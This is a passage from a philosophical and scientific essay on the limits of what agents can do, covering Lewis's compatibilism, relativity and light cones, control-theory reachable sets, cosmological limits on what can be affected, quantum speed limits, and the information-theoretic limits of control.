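Lewis began "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981) by putting his hand down on his desk. He was a compatibilist who did not believe in determinism, but he supposed for the sake of argument that the past and the laws had determined this act, and that he could have raised his hand instead. If he had raised it, the past or the laws would have had to be different. Uzquiano's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* presents this as a dilemma, because we seem unable to change either.

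Some compatibilists hold that if an agent had acted differently, the past would have been different but the actual laws would still have held. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) develops a version of this view. Lewis held instead that the laws would have been different. On his theory, if he had raised his hand, history would have been exactly the same until shortly beforehand, when a tiny event contrary to the actual laws, perhaps the firing of a few neurons, would have led him to raise it.

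Lewis answered the objection that his view gives people a marvellous power over the laws by distinguishing two senses of being "able to break a law". In the weak sense, a person is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would be broken. In the strong sense, she is able to do something that would itself break a law or would cause an event that did. A person who could throw a stone faster than light would have the strong ability, because her throw would cause the stone to break a law. Lewis thought that nobody has the strong ability and that he needed only the weak one to raise his hand. Raising his hand would not itself break a law, and he would not have caused the small miracle, because it would have happened before he moved.

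Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to reject: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. There are independent reasons to reject it. Suppose the controller takes an umbrella to work only when rain is forecast. She can take it today, and if she did, it would be because rain was forecast. But she cannot cause rain to be forecast.

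Lewis's two senses give two ways of understanding "no choice" in the consequence argument. According to Šuster's *Arguing about Free Will*, the laws are avoidable in the weak sense, since the controller could have made a call that would have required them to be different, so step 5 is false. In the strong sense, step 5 is true but Beta is invalid, because the controller could still have picked up the telephone even though nobody can do anything that would break a law or cause one to be broken.

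Lewis's distinction also separates the call from the warning. The controller needs only the weak ability to ring her supervisor, but she would need the strong one to warn the crew from Earth within 3 minutes, because she would have to cause a signal to travel faster than light. So a compatibilist can accept that the laws rule out both acts and still explain why the warning was beyond her in a way the call was not.

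However, Lewis has not shown that the controller was able to make the call. He assumes that people are sometimes able to do things they don't do, and shows that this does not commit anyone to believing in magical powers. An incompatibilist can reply that she would have needed a small miracle before she could make the call, and that it was not up to her whether one occurred. In *Local-Miracle Compatibilism*, Fischer (2021) grants that Lewis's reply may work against some versions of the consequence argument, but does not accept that it answers the whole challenge.

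Beebee (2003) argued in *Local Miracle Compatibilism* that Lewis cannot rule out the strong ability. Decisions are the difficult case. Suppose the controller was able to decide to ring her supervisor but never did. If she had decided to, on Lewis's theory a small miracle would have occurred at about that time. But deciding is something she does, and the decision itself might have been the miracle. She would then have been able to do something that itself broke a law of nature, which is the strong ability Lewis said nobody has.

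One answer to Beebee is that the miracle, or breach of physical law, would still have come before the decision. On Lewis's theory, the situations most like the actual one are those with the smallest miracle. A decision presumably involves a great many neurons, so it would take a smaller miracle for a few neurons to fire and lead to the decision in the ordinary way than for the whole decision to appear from nowhere. The miracle would then have been a cause of the agent's decision, not the decision itself. Beebee could ask how we know that those first few neurons are not already part of the decision. If an act of will is just the earliest part of an action, as Clarke and Reed suggest, it is hard to be sure that anything came before it. Graham (2008), in *A defense of local miracle compatibilism*, argued that one earlier answer to Beebee fails and offered another.

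Even if Lewis is right that nobody can do anything that would break a law, that principle explains only some of the things people cannot do. It explains why the controller cannot warn the crew in time, but not why her colleague cannot use the telephone, since the colleague would break no more laws by dialling a number than the controller would. Ginet raised a similar objection. Pendergraft, in *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism*, replies that the principle was meant only to show that compatibilists are not committed to anything outlandish, so it need not explain every inability.

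Lewis left an outline of a more general account, "Nihil Obstat", among his papers when he died in 2001, and Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle have published a commentary on it. On this account, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it, and an obstacle is something that would still have prevented her if things had been slightly different. The colleague's dread, if severe, is an obstacle by this test. So is the distance to Mars, because moving the spacecraft a few thousand kilometres or waking the controller an hour earlier would not have got a new message there within 3 minutes. The causes of the controller not ringing her supervisor may have been much more fragile. Perhaps she glanced at the clock and started thinking about lunch, and a slightly different glance would have reminded her to call. If determinism is true, those causes determined that she would not ring,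 but they were not obstacles.

This seems to me the clearest compatibilist way to mark the difference between the call and the warning.

It is less clear how much things can differ and still count as only "slightly" different. Kearl and Wallace add that Lewis's account has the same gap as the one based on available actions. Lewis explained what people can do in terms of basic actions, such as deciding, but had no theory of basic actions. An incompatibilist will also say that a fragile cause, while present, prevents a call as effectively as a robust one.

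### Script or constraint

In the consequence argument, the laws and the initial state of the world together settle everything that happens later. The speed-limit picture suggests that the laws are more like a speed limit, which rules out some journeys and leaves the driver to choose among the rest.

In *Laws Loosened*, Helen Steward (2022) argues that all the laws of nature could constrain what happens without settling all of it. A country's laws constrain its citizens in this way. They may require parents to register a child's birth within 42 days, for example, but the parents can choose the day. Laws of this kind need not be vague or have exceptions. Steward imagines a world whose only law is that everything red turns blue after ten seconds and red again ten seconds later. Nothing ever breaks this law, but it leaves almost everything else in that world open.

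Steward is an incompatibilist, so she needs determinism to be false, but she does not think that merely replacing strict laws with laws of chance helps. Robert Kane has suggested that networks of neurons might amplify tiny quantum events until they affect a difficult decision. Steward asks whether the person has any control over which quantum event occurs. If not, the decision seems to be a matter of luck, and if so, we need to know how she exercises that control. Steward's own answer is that agents, like other things, have powers, and that agents themselves settle what the laws leave open.

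Some physical laws fit her comparison. Conservation of energy would allow a puck sliding on frictionless ice to swerve in any direction if its speed stayed the same. But under Newton's second law, the puck goes straight unless a force pushes it sideways. Once we know all the forces, the equations usually allow only one path. So laws that each look like constraints can together determine what happens. Steward's red and blue world shows that laws could leave things open, but it doesn't show that our laws do.

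She replies that those who think physics rules out free will bear the burden of proof, and would have to show in detail that the actual laws leave no room for it. That demand is fair, but her own view faces a difficulty that Derk Pereboom has raised for similar views. Quantum mechanics fixes the probabilities of outcomes even where it does not fix which outcome will occur. If people's choices changed how often the outcomes occurred, they would violate those laws, and if their choices always happened to match the probabilities, it would be a remarkable coincidence.

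Frank Ramsey and David Lewis held that laws do not govern anything. On their view, the laws are the generalisations in the best summary of everything that ever happens, the one that best combines simplicity and information. Beebee (2000) defends this view against the objection that laws must, by definition, govern. If Beebee is right, the controller's decision not to ring is one of the facts that the laws summarise, and the laws do not make her decide that way. Steward thinks that such laws would pose no obvious threat to free will. But there would still be no signals faster than light, so the controller would still be unable to warn the crew. An incompatibilist might add that she has little control over a summary that already covers billions of years before her birth.

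Ismael does not think that physics shows we are unfree, and she blames the apparent conflict on two simplified pictures. When we deliberate, we picture ourselves outside the physical world, reaching in to move our bodies. When we think about physics, we picture particles whose movements the laws and the beginning of the universe have already settled. Each picture is useful for its own purpose, but they clash when combined. She compares freedom with solidity. When physicists discovered that tables are mostly empty space, we changed our idea of solidity instead of concluding that tables are not solid. The comparison makes it reasonable to hope that we can do the same for freedom, although it doesn't identify which step of the consequence argument is wrong.

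Steward would object that determinism threatens more than freedom, because a deterministic world would contain no agents, only things to which events happen. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from the same worry, that if the laws determine everything, an agent never seems to make anything happen. He studies it in simple mathematical worlds with the same laws everywhere, including Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns there, called gliders, hold together as they move across the grid. Biehl proposes that something counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, which is true of living things but also of soap bubbles. He then defines what it means for an entity to act and to perceive, but not to pursue a goal. His definitions show that acting can be distinguished from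 being acted on without supposing any gap in the laws. Steward would still not accept that the patterns act in her sense.

### "Could" as a product of search

In "Possibility and Could-ness" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, offered an account of "could" meant to work even if physical law fixes everything that happens. He asked what kind of process in a mind would produce the sense that several actions are open. He was partly answering people who say that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything else.

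He answered that it comes from search. A route-planning program starts at the driver's location, marks the junctions she can reach from there, then those she can reach from them, and so on. It calculates how long each route would take and selects the fastest. The program is deterministic, so it will always select the same route given the same map and starting point. But to find that route, it has to compare it with others, treating all of them as reachable.

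On Yudkowsky's account, people do something similar when they deliberate. The controller considers whether to ring her supervisor, send repair instructions or wait. She predicts what would follow from each, and prefers to send the instructions. "I could ring" means that her search included ringing as something she would do if she chose it, not that physical law left her choice open. If determinism is true, her comparison of the options is one of the steps by which the past causes her action. Had she valued her supervisor's advice more, the same process would have led her to ring.

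This explains well why a deterministic agent would have to think of itself as having options, but it explains less well when such thoughts are true. The new recruit, who believes that radio messages arrive instantly, also searches through his options and marks "warn the crew in time" as something he could do. He is wrong, so being able to do something must require more than having marked it as something one could do.

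Yudkowsky could say that a label is correct if the outcome would follow from choosing the action. That deals with the recruit's case, because his message would be late. But this test is very close to Moore's version of the conditional analysis, and Lehrer's candy example is a problem for both. The colleague who doesn't know she dreads telephones may include ringing in her search and correctly predict that the call would go through if she chose to make it. If her dread guarantees that the search will never end in that choice, the label is correct by this test, but she still can't ring. An incompatibilist will say that, if determinism is true, the controller is in the same position with every option she doesn't take. To resist this, a compatibilist has to explain how a search that rejects an option because of what the agent values differs from one that a phobia prevents from selecting it.

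## How far and how fast can an action take effect?

Philosophers disagree about whether the controller could have phoned her supervisor, but they agree that the speed of light kept her from warning the crew in time. Physicists can calculate such limits for a radio message, a vehicle, the universe as a whole and a single atom.

### Why nothing outruns light

The case against faster-than-light signals rests on how special relativity treats the order of events, rather than on a failure to find such signals. According to the theory, people moving relative to one another can disagree about how much time passes between two events. They will agree on which came first if light could travel from one event to the other, but may disagree if the events are too far apart for that. Disagreement about the order causes no contradiction as long as neither event can influence the other.

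Suppose, though, that the controller had a transmitter whose signals travelled at four times the speed of light, so that her message crossed the 12 light-minutes to Mars in 3 minutes. For someone on a ship flying from Earth towards Mars at speed *v*, the time between sending and arrival would be

> t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *t* is 3 minutes, *x* is 12 light-minutes and *c* is the speed of light. If the ship travels at half the speed of light, *t′* is about −3.5 minutes, so for its passengers the message arrives before it leaves.

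Suppose the ship passes Mars just as the message arrives, and that it carries the same kind of transmitter, which sends signals at four times the speed of light relative to the ship. If the ship replies immediately, the reply reaches Earth about 26 seconds before the controller sends her message. She could read the reply and then decide not to send the message it answers. Anyone who could throw Lewis's stone faster than light could set up the same contradiction. Physicists avoid it by concluding that no influence travels faster than light. They keep the other assumption, that the same laws hold for everyone in steady motion, because a great many experiments support it.

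Entanglement does not let an agent act faster than light. Measurements on two entangled particles can give matching results however far apart the particles are, but the person measuring one particle cannot choose her result, so she can't use it to send a message. Controlling an outcome means making it depend on what one does, and nothing she does to her particle changes what a colleague measuring the other one on Mars can expect to see.

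An event's future light cone is the set of places and times that a signal from the event could reach at or below the speed of light. The name comes from a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, where a flash of light spreads out in a V, or in a cone if the graph shows two dimensions of space. The past light cone is the same shape upside down and contains everything that could have influenced the event.

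If the controller sends a message now, it cannot affect the crew until minute 12. If they answer at once, she learns the result at minute 24. The pump fails at minute 3, but she will not see it fail until minute 15. Right now, she can neither observe nor affect anything that happens on the spacecraft in the 24 minutes between 12 minutes ago and 12 minutes from now, because those events lie outside both her light cones. She can predict some of them, as she did with the pump, but her prediction cannot help the crew until it reaches them.

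### Reachable sets

An agent may be unable to affect an event even if it lies inside her future light cone. Light can travel a kilometre in about 3 millionths of a second, but a driver needs far longer. Control theory, the mathematics of steering things such as vehicles and chemical plants, therefore uses the narrower idea of a reachable set, which contains all the states a system can get to from its present state within a given time, using the controls available.

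The simplest useful example is a vehicle on a straight, level track. It starts and finishes at rest, and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most *a*. The fastest way to cover a distance *d* is to accelerate as hard as possible for half the time and brake as hard as possible for the other half.

To see why, let *T* be the total time. After *t* seconds, the vehicle's speed can be at most *at*, because it started at rest. It can also be at most *a*(*T* − *t*), because it has only *T* − *t* seconds left in which to stop. A graph of its speed must therefore stay inside a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*/2. The area under the graph is the distance travelled, and the area of the triangle is

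> d = aT²/4, so T = 2√(d/a).

At an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than a falling stone's, the vehicle takes 20 seconds to cover 1,000 metres. It reaches 100 metres per second at the halfway point.

Engineers call this kind of control "bang-bang" because it uses only the two extremes. *Bang-Bang Boosting of RRTs* (2022) gives the general result that even when a vehicle may start and finish at any speed, the fastest plan still has at most two full-strength phases. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that without a limit on acceleration, ever greater accelerations could bring the travel time in the model as close to zero as one liked.

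Suppose the driver wants to be at rest at the 1,000-metre mark in 10 seconds. In that time she can travel at most 250 metres if she is to stop, so her goal is outside the reachable set. She can still state the goal exactly, in the same terms as an achievable one, and an engineer could enter it into a control program as easily as any other target.

She can also let the goal guide her, but it no longer determines how she should drive. She could accelerate for 5 seconds and brake for 5, which would leave her at rest but 750 metres short. She could accelerate for the whole 10 seconds, which would leave her 500 metres short and moving at 100 metres per second. If she then braked for another 10 seconds, she would stop at the right place but 10 seconds late. To choose, she has to know whether she cares most about the place, the time or the stopping. Ludwig's principle that a person attempting the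 impossible must use the means closest to success cannot be applied until someone decides what counts as close.

The limit also restricts how she can pursue goals that are only just within reach. If she has to stop 200 metres away in 10 seconds, she has some choice about when to accelerate and how hard. If the distance is 250 metres, she can only do it by accelerating as hard as possible and then braking as hard as possible. *On the Minimum Time Function Around the Origin* (2011) proves that, similarly, only full-strength controls lead to the edge of the reachable set for some more complicated systems over short times.

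The driver could achieve her goal by fitting a better engine, since an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared would be enough. The 10-second limit therefore comes from the vehicle, not the laws of nature. However, the formula is only an approximation, because it puts no limit on speed. For a trip of 12 light-minutes with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, it gives about 3.4 days and a top speed of half a per cent of the speed of light, which is accurate enough. For a trip of 4 light-years at the same acceleration, it gives 3.9 years, which is impossible because light itself would take 4 years.

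With relativity included, the trip takes about 5.6 years as measured from Earth if the passengers never feel an acceleration of more than 10 metres per second squared. *The Minkowski Wrap* (2026) finds that the quickest plan in its relativistic version of the problem is still bang-bang, with at most one switch. The equations contain an extra term, which is negligible at speeds far below that of light. Better engines enlarge the reachable set, but only within the light cone.

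### The affectable universe

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that because space is expanding, a light signal probably cannot reach every galaxy, however long it travels. He calls the part of the universe that we can still affect the "affectable universe". On the standard theory of cosmology, it is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the part of the universe we can see.

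Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving apart like marks on a stretching rubber band. According to the standard theory, the expansion is accelerating and will eventually double distances every 12 billion years. If it were already doing so, a flash of light would cross about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, measured by today's distances between galaxies. In the next 12 billion it would cross half as much, because the galaxies would be twice as far apart, and in the 12 billion after that a quarter as much. However long it travelled, it would never cross more than about 17.3 billion light-years on this measure. Ord's figure is slightly lower because distances are currently growing faster, in percentage terms, than they will later.

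In symbols, let *a*(*t*) now stand for the size of cosmic distances at time *t* relative to their size today. The furthest that light leaving now can go is

> D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the infinite future.

This total is finite if *a*(*t*) grows fast enough and infinite otherwise.

We can affect some galaxies that are receding from us faster than light. Galaxies now more than 14.4 billion light-years away are receding that fast, and the affectable universe extends beyond that distance. The space between us and these galaxies is growing, but none of them overtakes a light ray in its own neighbourhood. A ray we send can still reach some of them because, once it has crossed part of that space, it has less left to cross.

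The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year every year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. A person today can send light to those galaxies, but next year nobody on Earth will be able to affect them, however much they want to. Ord does not think this is a reason to hurry, because a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful voyage by that much. A delay of a billion years would put about 20% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 10 billion years about 80%. After about 150 billion years, our descendants could reach only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

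The controller has to wait twice as long to learn the result of her message as to affect the crew, and a similar difference applies to signals between galaxies. Only the galaxies within 8.2 billion light-years, or half the affectable radius, could receive a signal from us and get a reply back to us. There are about 2 billion of them. We could affect a galaxy 12 billion light-years away, but nobody here would ever learn the result. Someone could still send a message there intending to change something, just as people leave instructions to be followed after their deaths.

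These figures are upper limits. A signal may be too faint and stretched for anyone to detect by the time it reaches a distant galaxy. Travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a tenth as far, and so a thousandth of the volume, and they would have to keep regaining the speed they lost to the expansion of space. The number of galaxies is also uncertain, because astronomers may have missed many faint ones. Most importantly, the radius depends on how space will expand in the future.

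### If dark energy is weakening

Cosmologists attribute the accelerating expansion to dark energy, which makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. Nobody knows what it is. The standard theory assumes that its density never changes. Other theories describe it by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, *w*, which equals −1 if the density is constant. Ord sets out what would follow if *w* stayed at some other value. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) adds the possibility that the density of dark energy falls below zero.

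| Dark energy in the long run | What we could affect |
|---|---|
| Keeps the same density (*w* = −1) | A region 16.5 billion light-years in radius |
| Thins out slowly (*w* between −1 and −1/3) | A finite region of roughly similar size |
| Thins out quickly (*w* above −1/3) | Galaxies at any distance, given enough time |
| Becomes denser (*w* below −1) | Only what light can reach before the expansion tears everything apart |
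| Falls far enough below zero | Only what light can reach before the universe collapses |

When Ord wrote, the best measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. Since then, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped millions of galaxies, and the results suggest that dark energy has been weakening. According to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the evidence from DESI's first three years is 2.3 sigma on its own and between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma when combined with other measurements, including those of exploding stars. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

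In *DESI Dark Secrets* (Abreu and Turner, 2025), the combined data fit the formula

> w = −0.7 − (1 − a)

where *a* is again the size of cosmic distances relative to today. If this formula held forever, *w* would rise above −1/3 once distances had grown by about 37%, and it would continue to rise. Dark energy would thin out, matter would slow the expansion, and Ord's finite limit would disappear. With enough time, a signal sent today could reach any galaxy.

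However, the formula may predict the future poorly. Cosmologists use it to test whether dark energy changes, but Abreu and Turner argue that it describes physical theories of dark energy badly. The formula implies that the density of dark energy peaked when distances were about two-thirds of their present size and then fell quickly, which no simple theory would predict. None of the theories they tried with a clearer physical basis fitted the DESI data significantly better than a constant density. They found the evidence for a change "intriguing but not conclusive".

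In November 2026, cosmologists were still divided over whether dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced by the DESI result. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but George Efstathiou of Cambridge says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another large survey, the Dark Energy Survey, do not quite fit the standard theory either. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a DESI result from July had moved part of the evidence back towards that theory.

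Some theories that fit the newer data predict that the universe will collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, estimate from the best fit of one such theory that the universe will last 33 billion years, of which nearly 14 billion have passed. The time remaining would then limit what we could affect, even though the expansion of space would no longer be carrying galaxies out of reach.

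The newer results make it less certain that a permanent limit exists, but they do not yet give a better figure for it than 16.5 billion light-years. Even a firm discovery that dark energy has weakened would not settle whether there is a limit, because that depends on the whole future of the expansion and surveys measure only its past. This uncertainty does not affect the controller, since the expansion of space has no measurable effect over the distance between Earth and Mars.

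### Quantum speed limits

A change also takes time when nothing has to travel. In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are fully distinguishable, or "orthogonal", if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found a minimum time for an isolated system to get from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

> T ≥ πħ / (2ΔE)

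Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A quantum system need not have one definite energy, and Δ*E* measures the spread of its possible energies.

On its own, this bound would let a system with very little energy on average change as fast as one liked, provided that the spread was large enough. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed that gap with a second bound:

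> T ≥ πħ / (2E)

*E* is the system's average energy above its ground state, the state of lowest energy. Both bounds apply, so the minimum time is the longer of the two. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, note that a system can reach both bounds exactly only when Δ*E* equals *E*.

The simplest system that changes as fast as its average energy allows is an equal superposition of two states, one with no energy above the ground state and one with energy 2*E*, which gives an average of *E*. Each part has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock at a rate proportional to that part's energy. The first part's phase stands still, and the second's turns through 2*E*/*ħ* radians a second. After πħ/(2*E*) seconds, the second phase has made half a turn, or π radians, and the system is fully distinguishable from its starting state. After the same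 time again, the system is back where it started.

Margolus and Levitin proved that no other mixture with the same average energy can be faster. Let *S*(*t*) be the overlap between the starting state and the state at time *t*, which is 1 at the start and 0 when the two are fully distinguishable. Using the fact that cos *x* is never less than 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*) when *x* is zero or more, they showed that

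> Re S(t) ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S(t)

where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so 2*Et*/(πħ) must be at least 1. That gives the bound.

A system with an average energy of one electronvolt, about that of a particle of infrared light, needs at least about a millionth of a billionth of a second to change from one state to another distinguishable from it. A system going through a long series of distinguishable states, as a computer does, needs at least about twice as long for each step as one switching back and forth between two. An additional joule of energy can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ steps a second, which is far above the rate of any brain or computer.

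The speed of light can prevent the controller from sending a message in time, but not from deciding to send it. Quantum speed limits apply to the decision too, if deciding is a change in the brain. For her finger to depend reliably on whether she has decided to press the key, her brain's state after deciding must differ from its state before by enough to affect her nerves. Margolus and Levitin's proof gives nearly the same minimum time for states that are almost fully distinguishable, so she cannot escape the limit by deciding a little less clearly. No agent with finite energy could decide instantly or change its mind infinitely often in a second.

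But the bounds depend on energy and not on what a decision is about, so they do not restrict what she can decide. They allow her to decide to warn the crew within 3 minutes as quickly as she could decide to warn them within 15. If she can't make the first decision, it is because she knows about the delay. The bounds also do not guarantee that a system with plenty of energy will change at all. Margolus and Levitin mention an isolated atom with one exact energy, which stays in the same state forever. Its energy spread is zero, so Mandelstam and Tamm's minimum time is infinite.

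The speed of light can also delay a decision when the people making it are far apart. If the controller proposes a plan and needs the crew's agreement, she must wait at least 24 minutes for their answer. A single agent with half its brain on Earth and half at Mars would have the same difficulty, since neither half could use anything the other had learned in the last 12 minutes.

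## What does control cost in energy and information?

Speed limits restrict how soon an action can take effect. An agent also has to choose the right action, which often takes information. Storing and clearing that information uses energy. Engineers and physicists have worked out the minimum amounts of information and energy needed.

### Why reliability takes information

Someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a box. An agent wants the coin to end heads up, but she can only leave it alone or pull a lever that turns it over. She can succeed every time if she knows which face is up, but otherwise she has an even chance whatever she does.

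One of her two actions is certain to produce heads, so she can make the coin end heads up given all the facts. She can't do so given only what she knows, because she is missing one fact. Information theory can measure how much that fact would help her.

The measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a system may be in several states *x* with probabilities *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

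> H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin under a box has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that is certainly heads has an entropy of 0, and one that is 90% likely to be heads has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

An agent who makes an outcome reliable gets the same result from many different starting points. This lowers entropy, because the possible final states are fewer, or less evenly likely, than the possible initial states. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this is not enough. If a coin always ends tails up, the entropy of its final state is zero, but an agent who wanted heads has failed.

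### Having enough responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already found a simpler limit in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. An agent who wants to keep something steady needs enough different responses to counter the different things that might disturb it. If two disturbances need different responses and she responds to both in the same way, she will fail to counter at least one of them.

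Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as an inequality:

> V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

*V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the responses, and *V*(*E*) is the variety that remains in the outcome. Each can be measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. *K* is buffering, which is anything that reduces the variety without a response from the agent.

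For example, the pump on the Mars spacecraft might fail in eight ways, and the crew might have four commands. If using the same command for every fault would always give eight different results, then choosing a command for each fault can at best reduce the results to two, because 3 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves 1 bit. A spare coolant tank that reduced the eight faults to four distinct effects would remove the remaining bit by buffering.

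The Principia Cybernetica Web page by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn rejects the common claim that a controller must have at least as much variety as its disturbances, because this stronger form of the law leaves out buffering. Their counterexample is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment because moving on is a good response to almost anything harmful.

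*W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. The law follows from counting the ways disturbances and responses can be paired, so it would hold even in a world with no top speed and no conservation of energy. Some limits on what agents can bring about therefore do not come from physics.

### What a sensor is worth

An agent needs enough responses and must also match them to the disturbances. The crew could have eight commands for eight faults and still fail if they could not tell which fault had occurred. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how much such knowledge can help.

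They compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller, or feedback controller, observes the system first and lets the observation affect what it does. The theorem is

> ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes from the system. ΔH(open) is the most that any controller could remove with the same set of actions but without measuring the system. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's initial state *X* and the controller's state *C*, which is how much the measurement reduces uncertainty about *X*. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH(open).

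The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* uses the fact that, once the sensor has given a reading, a feedback controller is in the same position as a blind controller that started with less uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*C*) on average, and the controller can remove at most ΔH(open) of it. The final entropy is therefore at least *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*C*) − ΔH(open), and rearranging gives the theorem.

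The coin is the simplest case. Turning it over swaps heads and tails, and leaving it alone does nothing, so neither action makes one face more likely than the other. An agent who can't see the coin therefore removes 0 bits of entropy. If she has a sensor that reports the face under the box but is wrong 10% of the time, she can turn the coin over when the sensor reports tails and leave it when the sensor reports heads. The coin then ends up tails only when the sensor was wrong, which is 10% of the time. The sensor supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information, and she removes 0.53 bits of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

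| How often the sensor is wrong | Information it supplies | How often the coin ends tails up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 1% |
| Never | 1 bit | Never |

The strength of her desire does not appear in this calculation. Whether she is mildly curious to see heads or her life depends on it, she will fail one time in ten with the 10% sensor and the two actions. Wanting heads more could help her only by leading her to do something else, such as taking more readings. If she took three independent readings and went with the majority, she would fail 2.8% of the time. This improvement is consistent with the theorem because the extra readings would give her more information.

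A sensor that is always wrong also supplies a full bit. If the agent trusts it, the coin will end tails up every time, the opposite of what she wants. Touchette and Lloyd still count this controller as optimal, because it removes all the entropy. She could fix the problem by reversing her response to each reading, but only if she knew the sensor was always wrong. The theorem limits how predictable she can make the coin, whichever face she wants.

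She could also do without a sensor if she had a different action. A machine that shook the coin until a magnet caught it heads up would not need to read it, because both faces would lead to the same result. ΔH(open) would then be 1 bit. So the theorem does not imply that every reliable outcome needs an informed agent. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses it in reverse to infer how much information a controller has from what it achieves. In one example, the state is a string of five binary digits, and the controller can reset the string to zeros only by naming it. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit, so a controller that removes 2.17 bits must have at least 1.17 bits of information. The controller in the example actually has 4 bits, because it can see the first four digits. The inference is therefore sound, but the estimate can be far too low.

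A little information can make a large difference. In the earlier case of the failed pump, one of 100 codes would restart it. Suppose the pump's controls have been scrambled into one of about a million equally likely settings (20 bits), and the right code returns them to normal from any setting. A controller who picks a code at random has a 1% chance of success and removes 0.2 of the 20 bits on average, while one who knows the code removes all 20. Knowing which of the 100 codes is right takes only 6.6 bits, but it lets the controller remove 19.8 more bits on average.

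The theorem still holds because ΔH(open) is the most that blind action could achieve from *any* starting point, including one where everybody already knew the code. From there, sending the code would remove 20 bits without any observation. *Proof Explained* shows that the inequality would be false if one compared the two controllers from the same starting point. Using the maximum over all starting points makes the inequality true, but we can sometimes learn little from it about how useful a fact is to a particular agent.

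### Keeping an unstable system in place

Some systems make the agent pay for information continually. Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, a formula that produces chaotic behaviour from a simple rule:

> xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

With *r* = 3.7825, a system at *x* ≈ 0.7355 would stay there forever, but near that value even a tiny error grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. In the simulation, a controller measured *x* and made small changes to *r* whenever *x* came close to that value. The controller started at step 50 and held the system near the value until it stopped at step 150, when the instability returned at once.

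A controller that changed *r* without measuring *x* would only be another disturbance. To hold the system in place, it must take in information at least as fast as the errors grow. If they grow by a factor of 1.8 each step, it needs at least about 0.8 bits a step. Similarly, a broom balanced on a person's hand soon falls if she closes her eyes, although her arm is as strong and quick as before.

The speed of light makes this limit harder to work within. Suppose something on the Mars spacecraft drifts so that any error doubles every minute. A correction from the flight controller would arrive 24 minutes after the readings it was based on. In that time an error would double 24 times, growing by a factor of about 17 million, so a hundredth of a millimetre would become about 170 metres. No realistic sensor is precise enough to make up for that, so the crew would have to steer.

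### The cost of forgetting

Once the agent with the perfect sensor has turned the coin heads up, the coin's state is certain, but the sensor's record still holds either "heads" or "tails", each with a probability of one half. To reuse that memory for another coin, she has to clear it.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that clearing a memory must release heat. Erasure takes a memory that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one. This lowers the memory's entropy by 1 bit, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, gives the usual form of the bound:

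> Q ≥ kT ln 2

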